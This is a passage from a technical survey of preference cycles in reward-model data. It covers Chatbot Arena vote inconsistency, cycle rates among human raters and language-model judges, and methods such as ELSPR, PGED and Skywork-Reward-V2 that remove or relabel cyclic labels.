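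One can also weight each reversal by the size of the majority it overrules. The best ranking is then the Kemeny ranking, which overrules the fewest votes. In Xing's example, the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, because no majority has to be overruled. A theorem by Saari and Merlin, which Jiang and colleagues cite, limits how far the Kemeny ranking can differ from a ranking by total votes. The top item of the Kemeny ranking always has more votes than its bottom item, and the Kemeny ranking always places the item with the most votes above the item with the fewest. Beyond these two guarantees, the orders can differ in any way. The fitted scores could therefore move A below B, but not below C.

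### A signed graph of raters and comparisons

Signed balance does apply to preference data if the nodes are raters and comparisons, and each rater is linked to every comparison they judged. The link is positive if the rater chose the left response and negative if they chose the right one. Raters can be people or language model judges.

Either response can be called left. Swapping the two flips the sign of every link at that comparison, which is a switching, so it changes neither the graph's balance nor its frustration index. Signs work here, although they failed for three numbered responses, because an arbitrary choice of labels now changes all the links at one node together.

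This graph has no triangles, because every link joins a rater to a comparison. Its shortest cycles contain two raters and two comparisons. Such a cycle is balanced if the raters agree on both comparisons or disagree on both, and unbalanced if they agree on only one. The graph is balanced exactly when the raters split into at most two camps that give opposite answers to every comparison. A balance test therefore shows whether the raters form such camps, but the answers within a camp need not fit any ranking.

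The table shows four panels of three raters who all compare A with B, B with C and A with C.

| Raters | Majority preferences | Fewest majorities to reverse | Frustration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rank A, B, C | Ranking | 0 | 0 |
| Two rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A | Ranking | 0 | 0 |
| All three prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | Cycle | 1 | 0 |
| One each ranks A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | Cycle | 1 | 2 |

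In the third panel, every rater has the same preference cycle, so they agree perfectly and the graph is balanced. In the fourth, every rater is consistent, but the graph is unbalanced. The comparisons are A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first item of each pair on the left, and the three raters' signs are + + −, − + + and + − +. No two of these rows are identical or exactly opposite, so at least two of the nine signs have to change to balance the graph. Two is also the highest frustration index possible for three raters and three comparisons, because if the camps are matched to any one rater's answers, each of the other raters differs from those answers, or from their opposites, at most once.

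If every rater judges every comparison, finding the frustration index is the same as solving the Gale–Berlekamp game. The game has a grid of light bulbs and a switch for every row and column. Each switch reverses all the bulbs in its line, and the aim is to leave as few bulbs lit as possible. Rows stand for raters, columns for comparisons and lit bulbs for negative links. Karpinski and Schudy note that the game is NP-hard and give a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the best solution. For a fixed percentage, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

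They also cite a result that in the worst starting position of a ten-by-ten grid, the best play leaves 35 bulbs lit. Two opposed camps can therefore account for at least 65 of the 100 answers that ten raters give to ten comparisons, whatever those answers are. So a two-camp split that fits 70% of the answers is weak evidence that the camps exist.

Another baseline is to put all the raters in one camp, so that the violated links are the minority votes. A second camp is worth considering only if it reduces the number of violated links by more than it would in randomised data. A small second camp might be people who misread the instructions and chose the worse response each time. Larger camps with real differences in taste will rarely be exact opposites, because people who disagree about tone may still agree about accuracy. The frustration index can therefore be high even when distinct groups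 exist.

The signs have to refer to the same order of responses for every rater. If an interface shows A on the left to some people and on the right to others, the analyst should record whether each person chose A, not whether they chose the left side. Otherwise, raters who always click on the left would appear to agree perfectly.

No published study appears to have applied this test to the data used to train reward models. Many of these datasets can't be tested this way, because the test needs several raters to judge the same comparisons. If each comparison has only one rater, the graph has no cycles and is balanced whatever the answers are.

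## Cycles in human votes on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better answer or a tie. These votes give log odds for pairs of models, and in July 2026 Xing tested whether the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. The sums are close to zero, but they deviate from it by more than chance would normally produce. The cause is hard to establish because each pair's result combines votes from many people on many prompts. It is also unclear how much the finding matters for reward models, which score individual responses rather than whole models.

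### Real votes and simulated votes

Xing began with 57,477 votes on 64 models and dropped the 31% that were ties. Xing then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and only the largest group of models linked by chains of these pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, so κ, the number of consistency checks, is 43.

The cyclic share was 4.2%, but some of that is noise. Even if every model had a true score, a hundred votes would rarely split exactly as the scores predict, and the deviations would not cancel around cycles. Xing estimated the noise with a bootstrap, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes, using those scores to simulate the same number of votes for each pair, and calculating the cyclic share of the simulated votes. Because the simulated votes were generated from a single set of scores, any cyclic share in them is noise.

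The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across 2,000 simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008). Subtracting the 2.5% average due to noise gives a rough estimate of 1.7% for the real cyclic share.

An inconsistency this small costs little in prediction. Xing shows that when log odds are small, using scores instead of each pair's true win rate loses about

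⅛ · (average of c(i, j)²)

units of information per vote, where c(i, j) is the cyclic part of a pair's log odds and pairs with more votes count for more. For the Arena votes this comes to 0.0038 bits, close to the measured loss of 0.0034 bits. After a rough correction for noise, the loss is about 0.0013 bits, which is what it costs to mispredict an even split by two percentage points.

The evidence comes from small departures from zero in many triangles of models, none of which is convincing by itself. In the most extreme triangle, the log odds differed from zero by about 3.0 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance in only about one in 370 triangles, but a search through 50 independent triangles would find at least one about 13% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from this test which scores to distrust, or conclude that any three models beat one another in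 a circle.

Changing the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200 left the result significant (p = 0.046 and 0.008). The treatment of ties mattered more. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the result was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Half wins pull log odds towards zero. If one model beats another 60 to 40 with 45 ties, the log odds are 0.41 without the ties and 0.28 with them. A tie can be a considered judgment that two answers are equally good, though Xing regards ties as mostly uninformative. The evidence of inconsistency is fairly strong for decisive votes and borderline when ties are included.

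### Uneven attention

Xing attributes the cycles to people noticing differences more easily in some pairs than in others. To support this, he or she reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which the right answers are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. Each extra level of difference between the bars raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive.

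Participants took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at the bar they already favour. Xing recommends that annotation platforms release response times, which might help to distinguish two equally good responses from two whose differences are hard to see.

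This test measured eyesight rather than preference, and its clearest finding is that sensitivity varies between people, not between pairs. But variation between people is enough to make the log odds of pooled votes inconsistent, even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose half of the raters have a slope of 0.45 and half have a slope of 2.70, and A is one level better than B, which is one level better than C. Then A beats B 77% of the time, and B beats C 77% of the time. A beats C 85% of the time, but scores that match the two 77% results would predict 92%.

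### Near-copies of one model

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, challenge the attention explanation with a much larger set of Arena votes, about 1.8 million on 129 models. They give each pair a multiplier that depends on how the two models are related:

log odds of preferring i to j = k(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j)).

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimate of k was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of model from the same generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against the same other models. The pattern was the same but weaker in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

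If similar answers are harder to tell apart, attention should make votes between near-copies less decisive, but they were more decisive. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their quirks, which cancel out in a comparison and leave less noise. If the random parts of two answers' appeal have a correlation of ρ, and those of unrelated models have none, then

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ),

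so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

The attention explanation could still hold if near-copies make the few remaining differences easier to notice. Xing's model allows attention to be high or low for any pair, so this finding rules out only its simplest version. Counting ties as half wins also lowers the multiplier for versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.19. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between such versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

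As in Xing's example of scores that reverse a majority, multipliers of this kind can produce a cyclic share but not a preference cycle, because the model with the higher score still wins most of the votes. The same is true of uneven attention, unless people also lean towards one side of a pair by default.

### Pooled prompts and intransitive voters

Pooling different prompts can also produce the near-copy pattern, even without correlated noise or differences in attention. Suppose an old and a new version of a model are both good at code and bad at poetry. The new version scores 2.5 on code and −1.5 on poetry, the old one scores 1.5 and −2.5, and a rival scores 0 on both. The votes on each kind of prompt fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If half of the prompts are about code and half are about poetry, the new version beats the old one 73% of the time. The new version beats the rival 55%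 of the time, and the old version beats the rival 45% of the time. Scores that match these results against the rival would give the new version only a 61% chance of beating the old one.

Pooling votes can create a preference cycle even when every vote is right. Suppose the quality of model A's answer to a prompt is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, all independently, and visitors always choose the better answer. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. A reward model could still predict every vote, because each answer has a definite quality even though the models have no consistent ranking.

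Bakshi and colleagues tested for effects of pooling by sorting prompts into 20 topics and scoring each model separately on each topic. The near-copy multipliers did not shrink, so broad differences between topics are not the main cause. But prompts within a topic also differ. In a separate experiment, each language model judge saw the same prompts repeatedly and chose among three answers each time. When the analysis pooled all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from its twin, with a shift of 0.10 in log odds. Within prompts, the shift was 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Pooling seems to be part of the cause, at least for these judges.

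The remaining possibility is that individual visitors have cyclic preferences among answers to the same prompt. Arena votes can't be used to test this, because a visitor sees only two answers to each prompt. But we can use them to look for cycles among the AI models, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows such cycles, and it predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did. Stable cycles among the AI models are therefore probably weak or rare, but this result is not evidence about whether individual people have cyclic preferences.

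The choice of pairs adds another uncertainty. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Arena's scores assume an unbiased sample of comparisons, and Xing's analysis covers only 74 of the 496 possible pairs of its 32 models. If some pairs were compared mostly in one month and others in another, different visitors would have judged them on different prompts. Bakshi and colleagues checked for this by giving every model a new score each week, and the multipliers barely changed.

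Arena votes can therefore be used to distinguish inconsistency from sampling noise and to show that inconsistency is greater among related models. They don't reveal whether it comes from uneven attention, the pooling of votes, or visitors whose own preferences are intransitive. To find that out, each person would have to compare at least three answers to the same prompt, two at a time and preferably more than once.

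### Which preference datasets can contain cycles

For reward models, the relevant cycles are those among responses to the same prompt. Many datasets cannot contain such cycles. If each prompt has only one comparison, no cycle can form. If one person ranks or scores the responses, the comparisons derived from that are transitive, even if the person was careless.

Data from online forums have the same limitation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million comparisons, taken largely from SHP-2, which covers Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, comment A counts as better than comment B if A was posted later but has a higher score. If A is better than B in this sense, and B is better than C, then A was also posted later than C and has a higher score, so these comparisons cannot form a cycle.

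| Dataset | Source of the comparisons | Cycles possible within a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | One visitor compares two answers | No |
| SHP-2 | Times and scores of forum comments | No |
| PRISM | One person rates two to four answers on a slider from 1 to 100 | No |
| UltraFeedback | Separate ratings for four criteria | Not within one criterion |
| MultiPref | Four people judge each pair of answers | Only if the prompt's pairs form a loop |
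| OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts | Labelers compare pairs of summaries, about eight times per post on average | Yes |
| OpenAI's book summaries | Labelers make up to three comparisons among three summaries | Yes |

The way a preference dataset is built can easily create cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) produced cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching criteria between comparisons, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. These cycles can be used to test whether a model can learn them, but they are not evidence that people produce them.

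The two OpenAI datasets are better places to look for cycles. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) explains that labelers compared several summaries of the same text because much of the work is reading the text. The Reddit collection is larger, with 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 texts in the version that Bakshi and colleagues analysed. They used it to test whether the near-copy effect also occurs among responses to one prompt. For two summaries by the same model, the multiplier was 1.17 in the full data but 1.02 in the part used to train the reward models, and they call the result inconclusive. They assign each summary a single quality value and do not count cycles.

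*FiRE* (2026) uses a similar design for translation research. For each sentence, it samples from the 15 possible pairs of six machine translations, and three people judge each sampled pair. The majority votes for some sentences could therefore form a cycle.

Cleaning the data first can also make a count of cycles too low. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, looks for cycles in reward-model data and corrects or down-weights the labels that cause them.

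### How often people produce cycles

In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) measured how often human comparisons of web search results form cycles. They took 12 search queries with 12 documents each and had online workers compare all 66 pairs for each query. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority decided the result.

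When workers had to choose one document, 97 of the 2,640 triples (3.7%) formed a preference cycle. The rate for individual queries ranged from 0% to 9%, while random choices would produce cycles in about 25% of triples. Hui and Berberich also cite an earlier study of six trained judges, in which 99% of triples were transitive. In that study, the same person judged all three pairs in a triple, whereas the crowd's results combine judgments from different people. This may explain part of the gap between 1% and 3.7%, but the two groups also differed in training.

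When workers could call a tie, only 75% of triples were transitive. Most of the failures involved at least two ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, so they were not preference cycles. One would expect this pattern if people can't see small differences but can see their sum. Among triples without ties, 98% were transitive.

Model responses may well produce more cycles than these documents did, because two or three samples from one language model are often much closer in quality. Hui and Berberich chose equal numbers of irrelevant, relevant and highly relevant documents, so only 12 of each query's 220 triples had three documents of the same grade.

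Random error could explain rates like these. Suppose someone has a true ranking of three items but reverses each choice with probability e. The choices form a cycle if the person reverses only the choice between the best and worst items, or reverses only the other two. The chance of a cycle is therefore

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

An error rate of just under 4% would produce the crowd's 3.7% cycle rate. But errors are usually more common between closely ranked items. If people reverse a fifth of the choices between neighbours and never confuse the best with the worst, the cycle rate is again only 4%. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that labels are accurate.

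Other evidence suggests that many judgments in human feedback are unstable. In an analysis of two human-feedback datasets, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

People can also be intransitive in a predictable way. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries on the same principle as the three models whose answers beat one another in a circle. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences and random variation. They chose the lotteries to provoke cycles, so their results don't show how often cycles occur in ordinary responses. The results do show that the rate depends heavily on the items, and that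 we can't assume every human cycle is a mistake.

Even for a single rater, a cycle may reflect a change in criteria. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using triples to check an annotator's consistency without repeating any question, but only if the annotator applies the same criteria throughout. A rater asked "Which response is better?" may judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone. Repeating the comparisons would help identify the cause of a cycle. A cycle due to random error will often disappear, while one due to a stable preference should return in the same direction. If a cycle returns, asking about accuracy and tone separately would show whether it comes from switching between them.

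## Language model judges and the removal of cyclic labels

A language model judge can compare every pair of responses to a prompt in seconds, so its labels often contain the loops that most human datasets lack. Several recent systems treat the resulting preference cycles as errors and delete or change labels to remove them. Cyclic labels seem less reliable than others, but largely because they involve close calls, which are not necessarily mistakes.

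### How often judges produce cycles

Published cycle rates range from under 1% to 64%, mostly because studies count different things. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) and Jahan and colleagues report the share of triples that form a cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Taming the Judge*, reports the share of prompts with at least one cycle among four responses. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with ten responses. The last column shows the rate expected if a judge tossed a coin for each pair.

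| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | Triples | 0.8% to 4.1% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triples | 4.7% | 25% |
| | Llama-4 | Triples | 12.2% | 25% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | Triples | 15.3% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Prompts with four responses | 5.0% | 62.5% |
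| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with four responses | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Coding prompts with ten responses | 64% | Almost 100% |
| | GPT-4o | Maths prompts with ten responses | 38% | Almost 100% |

Ten responses contain 120 triples, so GPT-4o's 64% could come from as few as 0.5% of all triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* shows the same gap. At most 4.1% of triples were cyclic overall, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. A few documents accounted for most of the cycles. On the worst one, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, more than random choices would produce on average.

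*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites evidence that intransitive judgments cluster on pairs of responses of similar quality, that ties account for 85–90% of transitivity violations, and that people also disagree with one another on close pairs. Human judges of search results similarly produced many transitivity violations involving ties but few outright cycles.

It is tempting to use a low cycle rate as a sign of a good judge, since it requires no human labels. Across judges this has some support. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), a reliability score learned for each judge had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely that judge produced cycles when rating summaries. But Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they gave one judge, Qwen3-32B, four different prompts. The prompts that made it more accurate also made it produce more cycles:

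| Accuracy | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 85.7% | 6.7% |
| 84.2% | 6.3% |
| 82.0% | 5.7% |
| 76.8% | 2.3% |

Their explanation is that a cautious prompt makes the judge call more ties, and a tie cannot be part of a preference cycle. Choosing the prompt with the fewest cycles would have meant choosing the least accurate one.

### Cycles that come from the order of presentation

Many judges favour whichever response they read first. Suppose a judge always does so, regardless of content. If it reads A before B, B before C, and C before A, its preferences form a cycle. If it reads A before C instead, they form a consistent ranking. If the order within each pair is random, about a quarter of its triples are cyclic, the same rate as if it chose by coin toss. But if the responses always appear in the order of a fixed list, no triples are cyclic, so a judge that ignores content can look perfectly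 consistent.

Real judges are less extreme. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which is compatible with chance. But both judges showed a significant effect of position on 24 of the 29 questions. A judge can favour the first response on some questions and the second on others, in which case averaging across questions hides most of the bias.

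The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this reduced non-transitivity by only 17% to 44% for stronger judges. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes non-transitive even on prompts where the order didn't change its verdicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected verdicts on over 96% of prompts, and averaging the two orders mostly left preferences near 50%. Letting the judge call ties worsened both position bias and non-transitivity.

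Swapping can also change which cycles appear. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had Llama 4 choose between violations of seven moral principles, sorted into blocks by severity. In the most severe block, one triple of principles was intransitive in both orders, and a second only after the swap. In the next block, each order gave a different intransitive triple. In the third, the choices were transitive in the original order but not in the swapped one. Someone who tested only one order would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which principles conflict.

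A cycle that remains after swapping the order of the responses is therefore better evidence about the responses than one that disappears. It may still be random error, so one also has to repeat the comparisons in each order to see whether the cycle recurs.

### ELSPR: dropping labels from tangled groups

Developers often train a smaller judge on the verdicts of a larger one, and any cycles in those verdicts become part of the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, filter out the cycles before training. For each prompt, they draw a tournament graph in which the nodes are responses and an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If the judge's verdict flips when the order of the responses is swapped, the pair gets arrows in both directions.

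They then look for groups of mutually reachable responses, known as strongly connected components. Two responses belong to the same group if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other responses. To find the group of a response R, one can collect the responses reachable from R and those from which R is reachable, then take the overlap. Every arrow inside a group lies on at least one cycle, while an arrow between groups never does, because there is no way back. The groups can therefore always be ranked, and all the inconsistency is inside them.

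Two-way arrows make these groups large. Suppose A beats C, but the judge's verdicts on A and B and on B and C both flip when the order of the responses is swapped. The arrows then also lead from C to B to A, so all three responses fall into one group even though they form no preference cycle. ELSPR calculates its rate of non-transitivity from these groups, so the rate is far higher than one based on counting cyclic triples would be, and the two cannot be compared directly.

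ELSPR also computes a structural entropy, which measures how clearly the preferences separate the responses. In its simplest form, structural entropy depends on how evenly the arrows are spread over the nodes. If q(i) is response i's share of all the losses, the normalised entropy of n responses is

H = −Σ q(i) · log q(i) / log n.

When four responses have a clear ranking, the losses are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and H is about 0.73. If every pair has arrows in both directions, all four have equal shares and H is 1. Lower entropy means clearer preferences but not necessarily better ones, since a judge that always chose the longer response would also have very clear preferences.

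The filter deletes the comparisons that create non-transitivity and keeps the transitive ones. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge trained on the filtered labels had a non-transitivity rate of 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the labels. This is a drop of 13.8 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Yu and colleagues call it a 13.8% reduction. The entropy fell by 0.088. Both figures measure the property that the filter selects for, so they are weak evidence about accuracy.

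The human check is more informative. Three annotators judged 1,000 comparisons, some that the filter had kept and some that it had discarded.

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree with one another | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| The model's label agrees with people | 80.6% | 51.2% |

The filter clearly finds less trustworthy labels, but roughly half of the labels it discarded matched the human verdict, so it removes about one good label for every bad one. The low agreement among the annotators suggests that many of these comparisons had no clear answer. Dropping them is reasonable because labels that are right half the time are of little use for training, but this is not evidence that cyclic labels are false.

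### PGED: merging several judges

If cycles come from the quirks of individual judges, combining judges should reduce them. PGED, a system by Hu and colleagues, has each judge compare every pair of responses and adds up the wins in one graph. If two judges prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, the graph has an arrow of weight 2 from A to B and an arrow of weight 1 from B to A.

The next step is to find the set of arrows with the least total weight whose removal leaves no cycles, which is the weighted feedback arc set problem. PGED solves it approximately by building an order from both ends. It puts any response without losses at the front and any response without wins at the back. When neither exists, it puts the response whose wins most exceed its losses at the front. It then deletes every arrow that points from a later response to an earlier one, and ranks the responses by how many others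 each can reach along the remaining arrows.

Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure can recover the truth. They assume that a true, transitive order exists, and that each judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability 0.5 − ε. If the true order ranks every pair, the probability of recovering it with N judges is at least

1 − 2m · e^(−Nε²/2),

where m is the number of pairs. For ten responses, m is 45. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the formula requires 375 judges for a 95% guarantee, and for three judges, the number used in most of the experiments, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The bound is loose, but even a majority of three such judges would be wrong on 22% of pairs. The theorem also concerns the best possible removal of arrows, whereas PGED uses an approximation.

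The judges' lack of independence is a bigger problem than their number. Language models learn from similar data and share biases, such as a preference for long answers. Adding judges averages out their separate errors but not the shared ones, so the resulting graph can be wrong even if it has no cycles.

The experimental results are still encouraging. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters judged them. The answers that PGED selected scored 56.98 on average, compared with 54.87 when it merged the judgments without removing cycles and 53.73 for a majority vote. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, removing cycles raised the score from 69.25 to 71.86, a gain of about four of the 164 problems.

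Part of the gain may come from the way PGED ranks responses, which is by counting how many others each one can reach in the graph. Responses that can all reach one another get the same count, so the rule cannot separate them. Such groups are common because every split vote creates arrows in both directions. If the version without cycle removal used the same rule, it would have had to order many responses arbitrarily. A comparison with other scoring methods is fairer. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the average was 53.07 before removing cycles and 55.02 after, but Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the judge's comparisons reached 53.88. Compared with the Bradley–Terry result, removal adds about 1.1 points instead of 2.

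PGED also selected training data for Llama-2-7B, choosing among eight responses to each instruction. The resulting model had a win rate of 53.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 47.1% for a model trained on randomly chosen responses. Choosing the longest response, which requires no judge, gave 50.0% and came within two points of PGED on the other three test sets.

### Repairing rewards before reinforcement learning

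Liu and colleagues apply the same idea during training. At each step, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. The method builds an order much as PGED does and deletes the comparisons that contradict it. Each response then gets a reward equal to its remaining wins minus losses, which the training algorithm rescales within the group.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and C beats D, but D beats A. A and B each have two wins and one loss, and C and D each have one win and two losses, so the rewards (wins minus losses) are +1, +1, −1 and −1. D's win over A is part of every cycle, and deleting it leaves the order A, B, C, D, with rewards of +2, +1, −1 and −2. If D's win was a mistake, the deletion usefully separates A from B. But if D really was better than A in some respect, the model is now trained away from D more strongly than the judge's verdicts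 supported.

The cycle incidence rate is the share of prompts with at least one cycle. The table of judges gives this rate for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With four responses per prompt, the rate is 5% to 9%, so the repair leaves the rewards unchanged for more than 90% of prompts.

The paper is unusual in testing other ways of dealing with cycles. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training on 1,000 prompts, with the standard deviation over five runs. The untrained model scored 49.1.

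| How the judge's comparisons become rewards | Score |
|---|---|
| Win rate, with cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Removing comparisons at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversing comparisons in conflict | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Removing comparisons that contradict the order | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The repair gained 1.3 points over plain win rates, which is only about two standard errors. Random removal gained nothing, so the choice of which comparisons to remove seems to matter. But HodgeRank, which keeps every comparison and fits scores to them as closely as possible, came within 0.4 points of the repair, a difference well within the noise, so most of the benefit is apparently available without deleting anything. GPT-4.1 graded the benchmark, so the result does not show whether people would prefer the repaired model.

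### How Skywork-Reward-V2 relabels data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest effort of this kind, which began with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In that paper, a label is "inconsistent" if it disagrees with a reward model or with a panel of language model judges. The pipeline does not search for cycles directly, but it will flag at least one label in any cycle. A reward model's scores can never form a cycle, so they must disagree with at least one of the labels that do.

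In the first stage, people carefully label a small set of pairs, and the developers test the current reward model on it. For each human-labelled pair, they then fetch similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the reward model is weaker. They fetch eight if the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 50% or less, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 60% brings in four similar pairs and a probability of 90% only one. Several language models relabel the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The developers run the cycle of training and testing eight times.

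The second stage has no human labelling. The pipeline keeps a pair's label if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with it, and sends the other pairs to the language models for relabelling. A second reward model, trained only on labels that people have verified, is used as a further check.

In tests on one round of the first stage, relabelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Adding similar human-labelled examples to their prompts raised it by another 0.9, and human curation raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. In a separate test, human annotation improved the score by 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had guidelines, search engines and other tools. The gains came mostly from new evidence about individual pairs, which checking labels against each other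 cannot supply.

The pipeline also reuses discarded pairs by reversing their labels. Training the largest model on these as well raised its average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that reversal did slightly worse than doing nothing, and *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, found removal more effective than flipping. The results probably differ because the evidence against the labels was stronger in some cases than in others. Reversing a label helps only if it is wrong well over half the time. Skywork's discarded pairs had failed checks that drew on human labels, whereas a cycle by itself shows only that one label in the loop conflicts with the others. ELSPR's discarded labels agreed with people 51.2% of the time, so reversing them would have been pointless.

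### From "cyclic" to "wrong"

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and there is a true ranking, then one or two of the three labels are wrong. These labels alone don't show which, but Liu and colleagues explain why comparing more responses helps. Suppose each label is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a third response ranks between two others. If the label on the outer pair is wrong, the three form a cycle when both other labels are right, which has probability p². If the label on the outer pair is right, they form a cycle only when both other labels are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, these probabilities are 81% and 1%, so a wrong label stands out quickly when many responses rank between the pair.

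Suppose a judge mislabels each pair of responses with probability p. For any pair, a third response that ranks above both or below both adds the same expected number of cycles, p(1 − p), whether the pair's label is right or wrong. Only responses ranked between the two therefore help detect a wrong label, and neighbours in the ranking have none between them. Since a judge is most likely to make mistakes on neighbours, removing cycles is good at finding gross errors, which should be rare, but can barely detect the common ones.

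Random removal is a necessary control, because training on fewer labels can itself change a model. Liu and colleagues include this control, as do Yu and colleagues, who remove a random 20% of the labels. It is not enough to show that cycles carry special information, because if cycles cluster on close pairs, removing cyclic labels will beat random removal simply by removing those pairs. A stronger control would remove the same number of labels where the judge was least confident, or where its verdict flipped when the order was swapped. Neither study reports a comparison with low-confidence removal, and Hu and colleagues do not compare their method with random removal of arrows. The low-confidence comparison would take little extra work, because developers usually have the judge's probabilities already.

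There is also some direct evidence that removing cycles does little to improve rankings. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* removed the smallest set of comparisons needed to break all cycles, then ranked the systems again. The new ranking was better than one based on plain win rate for one of four judges and equal or worse for the other three. The paper concludes that cycles are more useful for finding documents on which a judge is unreliable than for repairing the overall ranking.

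Deletion becomes riskier when the labels come from people with different tastes, or from a panel of judges meant to represent them. Suppose 80% of raters rank a set of responses in one order, 20% rank them in the reverse order, and each comparison goes to a rater chosen at random. Every rater is consistent, but each label independently has a 20% chance of going against the majority's order, as it would if all raters shared that order and made random errors 20% of the time. In both cases, 16% of triples are cyclic. No method that uses only the labels can distinguish the two cases, and with many responses, a filter that removes labels at odds with the best ranking will delete mostly the minority's preferences.

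PGED discards minority votes by design, even when the only cycle has two steps. A two-to-one vote creates arrows in both directions, and the system has to delete one of them to remove the cycle. Relabelling can go further, because reversing a minority's label turns it into an extra vote for the majority. When three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, breaking the cycle means overruling a two-thirds majority.

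If developers recorded who made each comparison, they could often tell error from disagreement. Random errors are spread across raters, while labels that reflect a minority view come from the same people and agree with one another. Developers could then use cycles to choose which comparisons to repeat before deciding whether to remove any.

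## Reward and preference models that keep cycles

Removing a cycle makes sense if the labels reflect a true ranking, but sometimes there is none. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the mathematician who described it in 1785. Each majority accurately reflects what the raters prefer. The majorities contradict each other only if we also assume that the group has a single ranking, an assumption built into a reward model that gives each response one score.

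Some researchers therefore treat cycles as information and build models that can represent them.

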